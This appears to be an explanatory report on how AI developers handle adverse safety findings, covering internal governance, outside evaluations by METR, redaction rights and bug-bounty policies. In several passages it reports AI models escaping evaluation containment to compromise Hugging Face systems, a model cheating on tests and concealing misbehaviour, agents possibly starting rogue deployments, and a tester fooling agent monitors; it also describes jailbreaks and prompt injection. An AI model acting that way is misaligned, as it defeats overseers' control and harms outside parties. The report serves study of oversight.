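# How AI developers act on or dismiss adverse safety findings about their own systems

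## What adverse safety findings are and who acts on them

An adverse safety finding is evidence, from any source, that an AI system or the practice around it is less safe than its developer claimed or assumed. A developer here is a company that trains and releases AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers test their models before release, and the large ones publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which risks the company measures and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A system card reports the tests and known risks of one model. Both depend on the company's beliefs about how its systems behave. An adverse finding casts doubt on one of those beliefs, and someone at the company has to decide whether to change the model, delay it, dispute the evidence or do nothing.

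Whether a finding is adverse depends on what the developer had claimed or believed about its system. A test showing that a model can find security flaws is adverse if the company had believed it couldn't, but not if the company had already announced the ability and restricted access because of it. Findings can also concern people and procedures, such as a laboratory's weak barriers between its experiments and the internet. Testers sometimes make mistakes, so a developer that declines to follow a finding has not necessarily done anything improper.

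### Five sources

In commissioned red-teaming, people or programs try, at the developer's request, to make a system fail or cause harm. Tests of dangerous capabilities are similar. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and try to draw out everything a determined attacker could get from it. In August 2026, based on its evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the top level of its cybersecurity scale (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had written that it had no model at that level.

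In an audit, someone other than those responsible for a system or company examines it against stated criteria. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something close to an audit when it reviewed how OpenAI had assessed the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. One of its recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds.

Staff warnings often have no formal test behind them. For example, expert testers told OpenAI that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off. Unsolicited outside reports come from people who have no contract with the company. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, some containing personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

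The remaining source is an incident, in which a system causes harm or does something its developer had not permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to contain them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI has called this its most severe event of this kind.

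### The path of a finding inside a developer

OpenAI has described in some detail how it handles adverse safety findings. Staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders. The company learns of incidents through automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users, and notices from regulators or the press, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements. Response teams then judge each incident's severity, look for its root cause and work out whether the law requires the company to report it.

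Under the Preparedness Framework, when a model may pose a risk of severe harm, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend other conditions or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership, which the group advises, appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and may renew them. The group also commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

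"Leadership" here means the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and may decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports and review decisions, which the board itself may reverse. This arrangement is weakest when an executive overrules the group, because the committee can correct a bad rejection only if it learns of it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. It does not promise that an executive who rejects the advice will record why, though it does commit to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary.

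Many findings never enter this chain. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that flatters its users or leaks someone's telephone number falls below both thresholds. The company's broader incident response plan may still cover such a case, but the Preparedness Framework does not guarantee that the advisory group will review it.

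Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has divided the authority differently. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, the CEO shared the final decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the safety policy. If they decided to deploy a model, they first had to send their decision, the capability report and any feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic's directors were to receive this material automatically, whereas OpenAI's board committee has the power to request it.

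OpenAI's safety rules have been changing since August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as rewriting its whole safety rulebook. OpenAI used milder wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and build on it. It has since published supplements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, still under the existing framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run and said that a framework to codify them was in preparation.

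The fullest supplement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review between stages. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the advisory group may examine decisions at every stage, and the board committee oversees them. The safeguards have therefore changed a good deal, but the April 2025 text still appears to govern who decides.

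### What can become of a finding

A developer's response can take several forms, and they shade into one another.

| Outcome | What the developer does | How an outsider could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on | Changes the system, the process or a decision | A change that others can check, ideally through a retest (a repeat of the original test after the fix) |
| Partly acted on | Makes some of the changes the finding calls for | A list of recommendations, marked as taken up or left |
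| Rejected with reasons | Declines to follow the finding and gives an argument | An argument that others can test |
| Deferred | Accepts the finding and postpones the response | A date or condition for the response |
| Reinterpreted as something milder | Answers a weaker claim than the one the reporter made | A gap between the original report and the developer's restatement |
| Dismissed | Ignores the finding, plays it down or explains it away | Silence, or a reply that no evidence could contradict |
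| Suppressed | Keeps the finding from people who could act on it | Often nothing, until someone leaks it |

One finding can lead to several of these outcomes in turn. The Hugging Face incident and the first Astra results led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and to put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which it estimated took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and a company has little reason to invent delays and expenses of that size.

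It is harder to judge how completely they changed practice. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they exceeded the limit by a wide margin. In response, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. "Partly acted on" seems a fair description of the August response as it stood on September 20.

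Deferral is the hardest outcome to classify while it is still under way. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August, OpenAI wrote stricter requirements and let some work on Astra continue under them, while much of the rest stayed paused. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether those requirements counted as the safeguards the framework called for. The promised revision of the framework would settle this in writing, but the August announcement gave no date for it. A postponement without a date or condition can become a dismissal without anyone deciding to dismiss the finding.

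### Telling a reasoned rejection from a dismissal

A developer that declines to act on a finding may be rejecting it with reasons or dismissing it, and a polite or long reply doesn't show which. It has rejected the finding with reasons if some observation would show its answer to be wrong and the person who reported the problem, or another independent person, could make that observation. This holds even if the developer's reasons later turn out to be bad. Otherwise, the developer has dismissed the finding, even if it happens to be right.

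A hard case is a jailbreak report that the developer marks as "intended behaviour". A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model provides what its training should make it refuse. Suppose a researcher shows that a model refuses to explain how to break into a car but explains it fully when asked for dialogue for a novel, and the developer replies that the model is working as designed.

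The reply may well be correct. Developers want their models to help novelists, much of the information is available in libraries, and a model that refused every crime scene would be a poor writing assistant. But the two words alone give the researcher nothing to check. The developer could point to a published rule that predates the report and permits the content, so that the researcher could compare it with the output. If the rule allows technical detail in fiction only where it is too vague to use, and the model's dialogue works as a manual, the reply is wrong. If the developer argues that the information is harmless, it also has to explain why the model refused to give it when asked directly. If it relies on the fictional setting, it has to explain what the setting changes when the instructions are the same. Quietly training the behaviour away a month later would also contradict the reply.

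In an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model resists misuse by the number of jailbreaks found through monitoring and reports, and by the time it takes to patch a newly known one. These are examples, and OpenAI does not commit to using them. A developer that did use them would improve its score each time it classed a reported jailbreak as intended behaviour, because that report would no longer be counted. This is a good reason to log such reports with the grounds for excluding them, and to let someone outside the team check a sample of the log.

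A link to the relevant rule and one sentence applying it would pass the test. This answers developers' fair objection that they cannot write an essay in reply to every message. A more serious difficulty arises when explaining a rule's exact limits would help people evade it. The developer can then show its reasoning to an independent reviewer in confidence, which still answers the second question.

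### What outsiders can see

Nobody outside the companies can tell how often developers dismiss adverse findings, because the public sees mainly the findings that someone published or leaked, or that came to light through visible harm. These cases are not a random sample, and they can make dismissal look either more or less common than it is.

A hypothetical example shows how selective disclosure can distort the apparent dismissal rate. Suppose a developer receives 100 findings, acts on 90 and dismisses 10, so the true dismissal rate is 10%. If half of the dismissed findings become public, through angry researchers or later accidents, but only a tenth of the fixed ones do, outsiders will see 5 dismissals among 14 cases and estimate the rate at 36%. If the developer instead publicises half of its fixes and only one dismissal leaks, outsiders will see 1 dismissal among 46 cases and estimate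 the rate at 2%. To correct these estimates, outsiders would need to know how likely each kind of finding was to become public, which they don't.

The same distortion can affect real disclosures. OpenAI made its six incidents public in September 2026, but the earliest dated from October 2025. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. Under its new procedure, any employee may flag a case, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Employees overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. According to a November account by 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over publication. The company's leadership appoints that group. Outsiders lack a regular count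 of all the cases staff have flagged, published or not, which would show them what share OpenAI discloses.

Confidentiality can hide good responses to safety findings as well as bad ones. Before METR published its gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked it to remove a passage comparing an early draft of a company paper with the published version, saying that drafts are confidential. METR complied and reported that its conclusions had not changed. But the passage concerned how OpenAI had followed up on one of METR's recommendations, so removing it left readers with less evidence for judging OpenAI's response. Readers know of the edit only because METR disclosed it in a note. Restrictive vendor policies can also deter researchers from looking for problems at all.

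Outside assessors working inside a company could see some of what never becomes public. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the participants in a pilot of this kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

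## Setting the terms for outside testers

Before testing begins, outside testers and the developer agree on what the testers can see and what they may disclose afterwards. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers. Such an agreement settles who does the testing, who pays, which models and documents the developer makes available, and how long the work may take. It also settles whether the developer may remove passages from the report, block its publication or withdraw partway through. A developer with enough of these powers may never need to dismiss an adverse finding, because it can keep the tester from making the finding or the public from reading it.

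### Choosing and paying the tester

Developers usually choose their outside testers, and they have good reasons to want to. The work takes rare skills, testers may handle valuable secrets, and it is hard to tell who is competent. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told a workshop that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy in which areas.

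A developer can pick a lenient tester, or decline to invite back one who embarrassed it. Deb Raji, a researcher and auditor, told the same workshop that AI auditors lacked protection against retaliation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's own requirements, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, though publishing the requirements makes a bad choice easier to spot.

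Outside testers can choose to evaluate any model that anyone can download, but they need the developer's consent to evaluate one that has not been released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three were of downloadable models from DeepSeek or Qwen.

Payment raises a similar problem. If the developer pays, a tester who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when someone else pays. There is also a case for developers paying, since they create the risk and can afford the work, while donors may lose interest. METR is funded mainly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers. It still received commitments of about $71 million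 over six months in 2026, according to its *Updates*. It also uses large amounts of free model access from AI companies. Few other testers could count on that much funding, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Refusing developers' money doesn't make METR fully independent of them, because it still needs access to unreleased models and internal documents, which they can withhold.

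### What the tester sees, and for how long

A tester who sees only the model has to rely on the developer's statements for much of the other information. In November 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, posed a low risk of automating AI research or of surviving on its own outside human control. METR based this judgement partly on statements from OpenAI, for example that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published the statements in a table, wrote that it had not verified them, and assumed that they were true.

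This was an honest way to report a conditional conclusion, but a developer that was wrong about its own training would have misled METR too. METR (2026) ran into a related limit when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worried that future models might learn to evade monitoring instead of learning to behave, and wrote that nobody could check this in a traditional test before release. A check would require deep access to internal systems.

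Access to internal documents can also change what a tester finds. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A tester with only the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

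Developers have reasons to keep outside testing short. Their staff must answer the testers' questions, a release may be waiting, and a long study may describe a model the company has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues accept the last point, noting that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep assessments, continuous automated monitoring, and quick reviews after a release or a serious incident.

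Short visits can still be productive if the access is good. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. The wider question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research required a longer study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews.

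### Redaction and approval

A right of approval gives a developer more control than a right to redact, because the developer can block the whole report instead of only removing facts from it. In August 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR noted at the time that this was not true of any other report on its website. OpenAI had the same power over the evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol.

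METR has been fairly open about how OpenAI used this power. Lucas Sato of METR listed material missing from the public GPT-5 report, including details of OpenAI's assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent the company. Sato wrote that none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not judge conclusions about safety. METR changed none of its conclusions in the review. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

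The informal understanding has not yet been seriously tested. METR's overall verdict was reassuring in all three cases, so OpenAI had little reason to block it. To its credit, OpenAI did let METR report that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

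METR tried different terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents at work inside these companies could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when companies release models.

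Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for an assessment from February 16 to March 16. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on the industry.

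The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

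That is an adverse finding about four of the most powerful companies in the industry, and none of them could veto it. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. A company could also leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.

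METR was unusually candid about the reasons for these concessions. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. The results included the silent exit and a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

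METR stands by its conclusions, and the claims it left out may well have been weak ones that a careful tester would drop anyway. But readers can't know whether METR would also have dropped an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company. The lack of comparisons also benefits companies, especially the one with the worst safeguards, because a finding about "the industry" puts less pressure on any one company than a finding that names it.

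### The silent exit

If developers can withdraw from an assessment silently, the public record can be distorted even when every published report is accurate. Suppose ten developers agree to be assessed and the tester reaches an adverse conclusion about four. If two of those four withdraw, the public sees eight assessments, two of them adverse, which is a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%. If all four withdraw, the public sees six assessments with no adverse conclusions.

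The example is invented, but something like it could have happened in METR's pilot. The private reports came before the decision on what to disclose, so a company could have read its own report and then withdrawn. Because METR knew that a participant could still withdraw, each company also had some leverage over a public report that it had no right to approve.

There is a decent argument for letting the companies withdraw, since assessing four developers on those terms is more useful than assessing none. No template for this kind of assessment existed, the companies could not foresee what METR would ask or find, and some might have refused to join if they couldn't leave.

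But a developer's right to withdraw need not include a right to hide the withdrawal. If the tester publishes the list of participants at the start, readers of the invented example would know that two of ten had left, and could work out that the true share of adverse results lay between 20%, if both missing results were good, and 40%, if both were bad. The developers would keep their secrets, and the public would lose much less information. Some companies would still object that people would assume the worst about an innocent withdrawal, such as one over a security problem, but they could address this by giving their reason for leaving.

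### Open conclusions and redacted evidence

METR's later agreements did not give it steadily more independence. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation came a month after the Frontier Risk Report and again needed OpenAI's approval. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

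By then, Anthropic had offered METR better terms. Under the arrangement, announced on October 15, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes the company as giving up any veto over publication. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, although Anthropic invited METR and banks can't refuse their examiners.

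The first major results came on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had already criticised the company publicly in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the models (METR, 2026).

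METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't examine the redacted evidence, but they know what kind of evidence is missing. Under the terms of the pilot, they would have known this only if METR had judged the gap highly relevant.

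That matters more when the science is unsettled. An accountant can state that a company's books are in order without publishing every invoice, because other accountants would apply much the same rules to the same invoices. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that research on loss of control is nowhere near that point. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't examine. METR's own assessment supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Other experts, who won't see that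 evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

| METR's work | Could the developer block publication? | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes | OpenAI's review removed details; conclusions unchanged, according to Sato |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Companies withheld some facts, not all of them noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, where a conclusion relied on non-public information | Conclusions unchanged, according to METR |
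| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Yes | No redactions |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Most of the key evidence redacted, and METR disclosed this |

### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on what the company says.

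| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | The risks of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
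| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across systems and internal processes | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, without excluding serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and checking to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

An audit near the bottom of this scale can offer a conditional conclusion, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did when it found that the risk was low if the unverified statements in its table, which came from OpenAI, were true. The Frontier Risk Report had some features of AAL-2, since METR looked at whole companies and saw a good deal of private information, but METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

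The levels measure how sure an auditor can be of its findings, but even an auditor that is very sure may not be allowed to publish them. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Adverse findings would at least reach people with the power to act on them. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if regular auditing becomes normal. That is a reason to read the proposal critically, though these contributors also know better than most people what access they have lacked.

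### The case for limits

Developers worry most about security. An outside tester with access to an unreleased model or its training methods gives thieves a second target, probably one with a smaller security budget. The worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

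METR (2026) describes its safeguards for developers' confidential information, which include six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and rules that let only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's output. Testers can also work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR now does at Anthropic, so that less material leaves the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

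Precautions of this kind also have a drawback. Under METR's policy, staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications. An employee may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should not remark that no laboratory is close to some capability. These rules are a sensible guard against leaks, but they also mean that the outsiders who know most about the developers have to be careful about what they say.

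Trade secrets are harder to argue about, because outsiders can't see what they are. METR agrees that developers may reasonably check reports for them, and a detail that helps competitors build stronger models faster could increase the danger. But a developer that decides alone what counts as secret can also remove whatever embarrasses it. It helps to fix the categories of secret in advance and to give the tester the right to say that a redaction was unjustified. Neither helps much if a category is very broad, and almost any good evidence about how fast a company's models are improving will interest its competitors. A regulator, or an independent person with access to the full text, could settle such disputes.

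Testers also make mistakes, and their measurements can be fragile. METR tried to estimate how long programming tasks would have to take a person before GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A developer could reasonably complain if a tester published only the most alarming of these numbers. METR published all three and wrote that none was a robust measurement.

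Giving a developer the chance to correct errors protects it from inaccurate findings without giving it a veto. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to point out factual mistakes, with safeguards against pressure to change the conclusions. The week's notice in METR's pilot served much the same purpose, and Jurkovic and colleagues improved part of their methodology after comments from Anthropic. If the two sides still disagree, the developer can publish its objection next to the report, where other researchers can judge it.

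## Handling reports from staff and outside researchers

Unlike testers whom a developer has invited, employees and uninvited researchers usually can't negotiate their terms before they start. They send a warning to whatever address they can find, and the developer's procedure for receiving and sorting reports, called its intake, determines whether anyone with authority reads it. A working intake has seven parts, and the person reporting can usually tell when one has failed.

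| Part of the intake | What the developer provides | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | An address or form that a stranger can find in minutes | Reports arrive through friends of the staff, or on social media |
| Scope | A list of the flaws it covers, and somewhere to send the others | Researchers have to guess, or get a rejection on grounds nobody had published |
| Acknowledgement | A reply from someone who has understood the report | Silence, or an automatic reply followed by silence |
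| Decision-maker | A named person or role with the power to order a change | Teams forward the report to one another |
| Deadline | A date for an answer and another for the fix | The report stays "under review" for months |
| Reasoned answer | A decision with grounds that others can test | A reply about something else, such as the release schedule |
| Appeal | A reader who did not make the first decision | The reporter goes to the press |

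Reports from outsiders tend to stall near the top of this table, and reports from employees near the bottom. An employee knows whom to write to, but that person may be responsible for the release that the report would delay.

### Channels and scope

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products receive reports of flaws. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample ranges from model developers such as OpenAI to sellers of data analysis software. They searched each company's security contact file (a standard file that websites publish), the main bug bounty platforms (which run programmes that pay people for reporting flaws) and the web. They found 168 policies and sorted the contents by subject. To check the sorting, two of them independently coded 100 passages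 about AI and agreed closely (kappa 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

No reporting channel was found for 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that build the models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. A researcher with a finding about a leading model can therefore usually find somewhere to send it, but the company may not accept that kind of finding.

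| Flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads) | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

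Piao and colleagues also give the figure for hallucination as 17%, apparently by dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven policies. The numbers are so small that one more company accepting jailbreaks would raise the rate from 27% to 36%. The percentages also leave out every company that doesn't mention the flaw, though some of these companies may still act on reports of it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI. The study covers what companies promise, which may differ from how they treat the reports they get.

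In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most did not systematically collect details that developers need to reproduce a fault, such as the model version and whether the person used the model through a website or another company's product.

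Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to find and fill in five forms. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that takes one report with six required answers and sends it to as many developers, agencies and databases as the reporter chooses. They have not yet shown that it produces more reports or faster fixes, and because they built a new system, they have some interest in finding fault with the old ones. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped with the design, which suggests the developers see the problem too.

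### Excluding jailbreaks

Eight of the eleven policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. This could be a way of dismissing findings before anyone has made them, or a sensible way to sort incoming reports.

Google and OpenAI have given good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who wrote it, and that preventing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI argued that flaws in models are a poor match for bounties because nobody can fix them directly, one at a time. A bounty programme works best when an engineer can reproduce a flaw, repair it and close the report. But anyone with a list of refused requests and a program that rewords them can generate jailbreaks in bulk, and the security engineers who would have to read them don't train the models.

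Google's arguments are weaker reasons for not wanting to hear about jailbreaks at all. The first, that the harm stays within the user's session, holds when a jailbreak makes a chatbot swear at the user, but fails when it produces working instructions for a poison, because the victims are outside the session. And a flaw that nobody can repair ought to weigh more in a decision about release than one an engineer can fix quickly.

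The exclusion is therefore reasonable if the company sends these reports to another channel where someone reads them. Eight vendors in the study, including OpenAI, offered a separate form or address for AI problems but did not pay for these reports. Piao and colleagues did not trace what happened to the reports, and they suggest that future studies look at which department receives them. Anthropic has tried a different approach by paying for universal jailbreaks, which unlock many forbidden subjects at once. This keeps most reports out of the bounty programme while still rewarding people for the most dangerous discoveries.

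The policies leave out other problems besides jailbreaks. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues analysed, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on the press, so it may exaggerate the share of these harms. Even so, if a member of the public sees a chatbot do something harmful, most bounty programmes probably won't accept a report of it.

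### Legal threats and disclosure deadlines

Software companies used to respond to some reports of flaws with legal action. In 2005 a security researcher, Michael Lynn, resigned from his job to describe a weakness in Cisco's routers at a conference. Cisco and his former employer went to court, and Lynn agreed not to discuss the material again. Researchers who feared this treatment could keep quiet and leave the flaw unfixed, or publish everything anonymously and help attackers.

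In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, adopted a compromise policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, usually whether or not a fix existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a limit of 90 days in 2014. It later added 30 days for users to install a fix that arrives on time, and it allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2025 it began a trial of announcing each report within a week, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues likewise gave OpenAI a set period before publishing their attack on ChatGPT.

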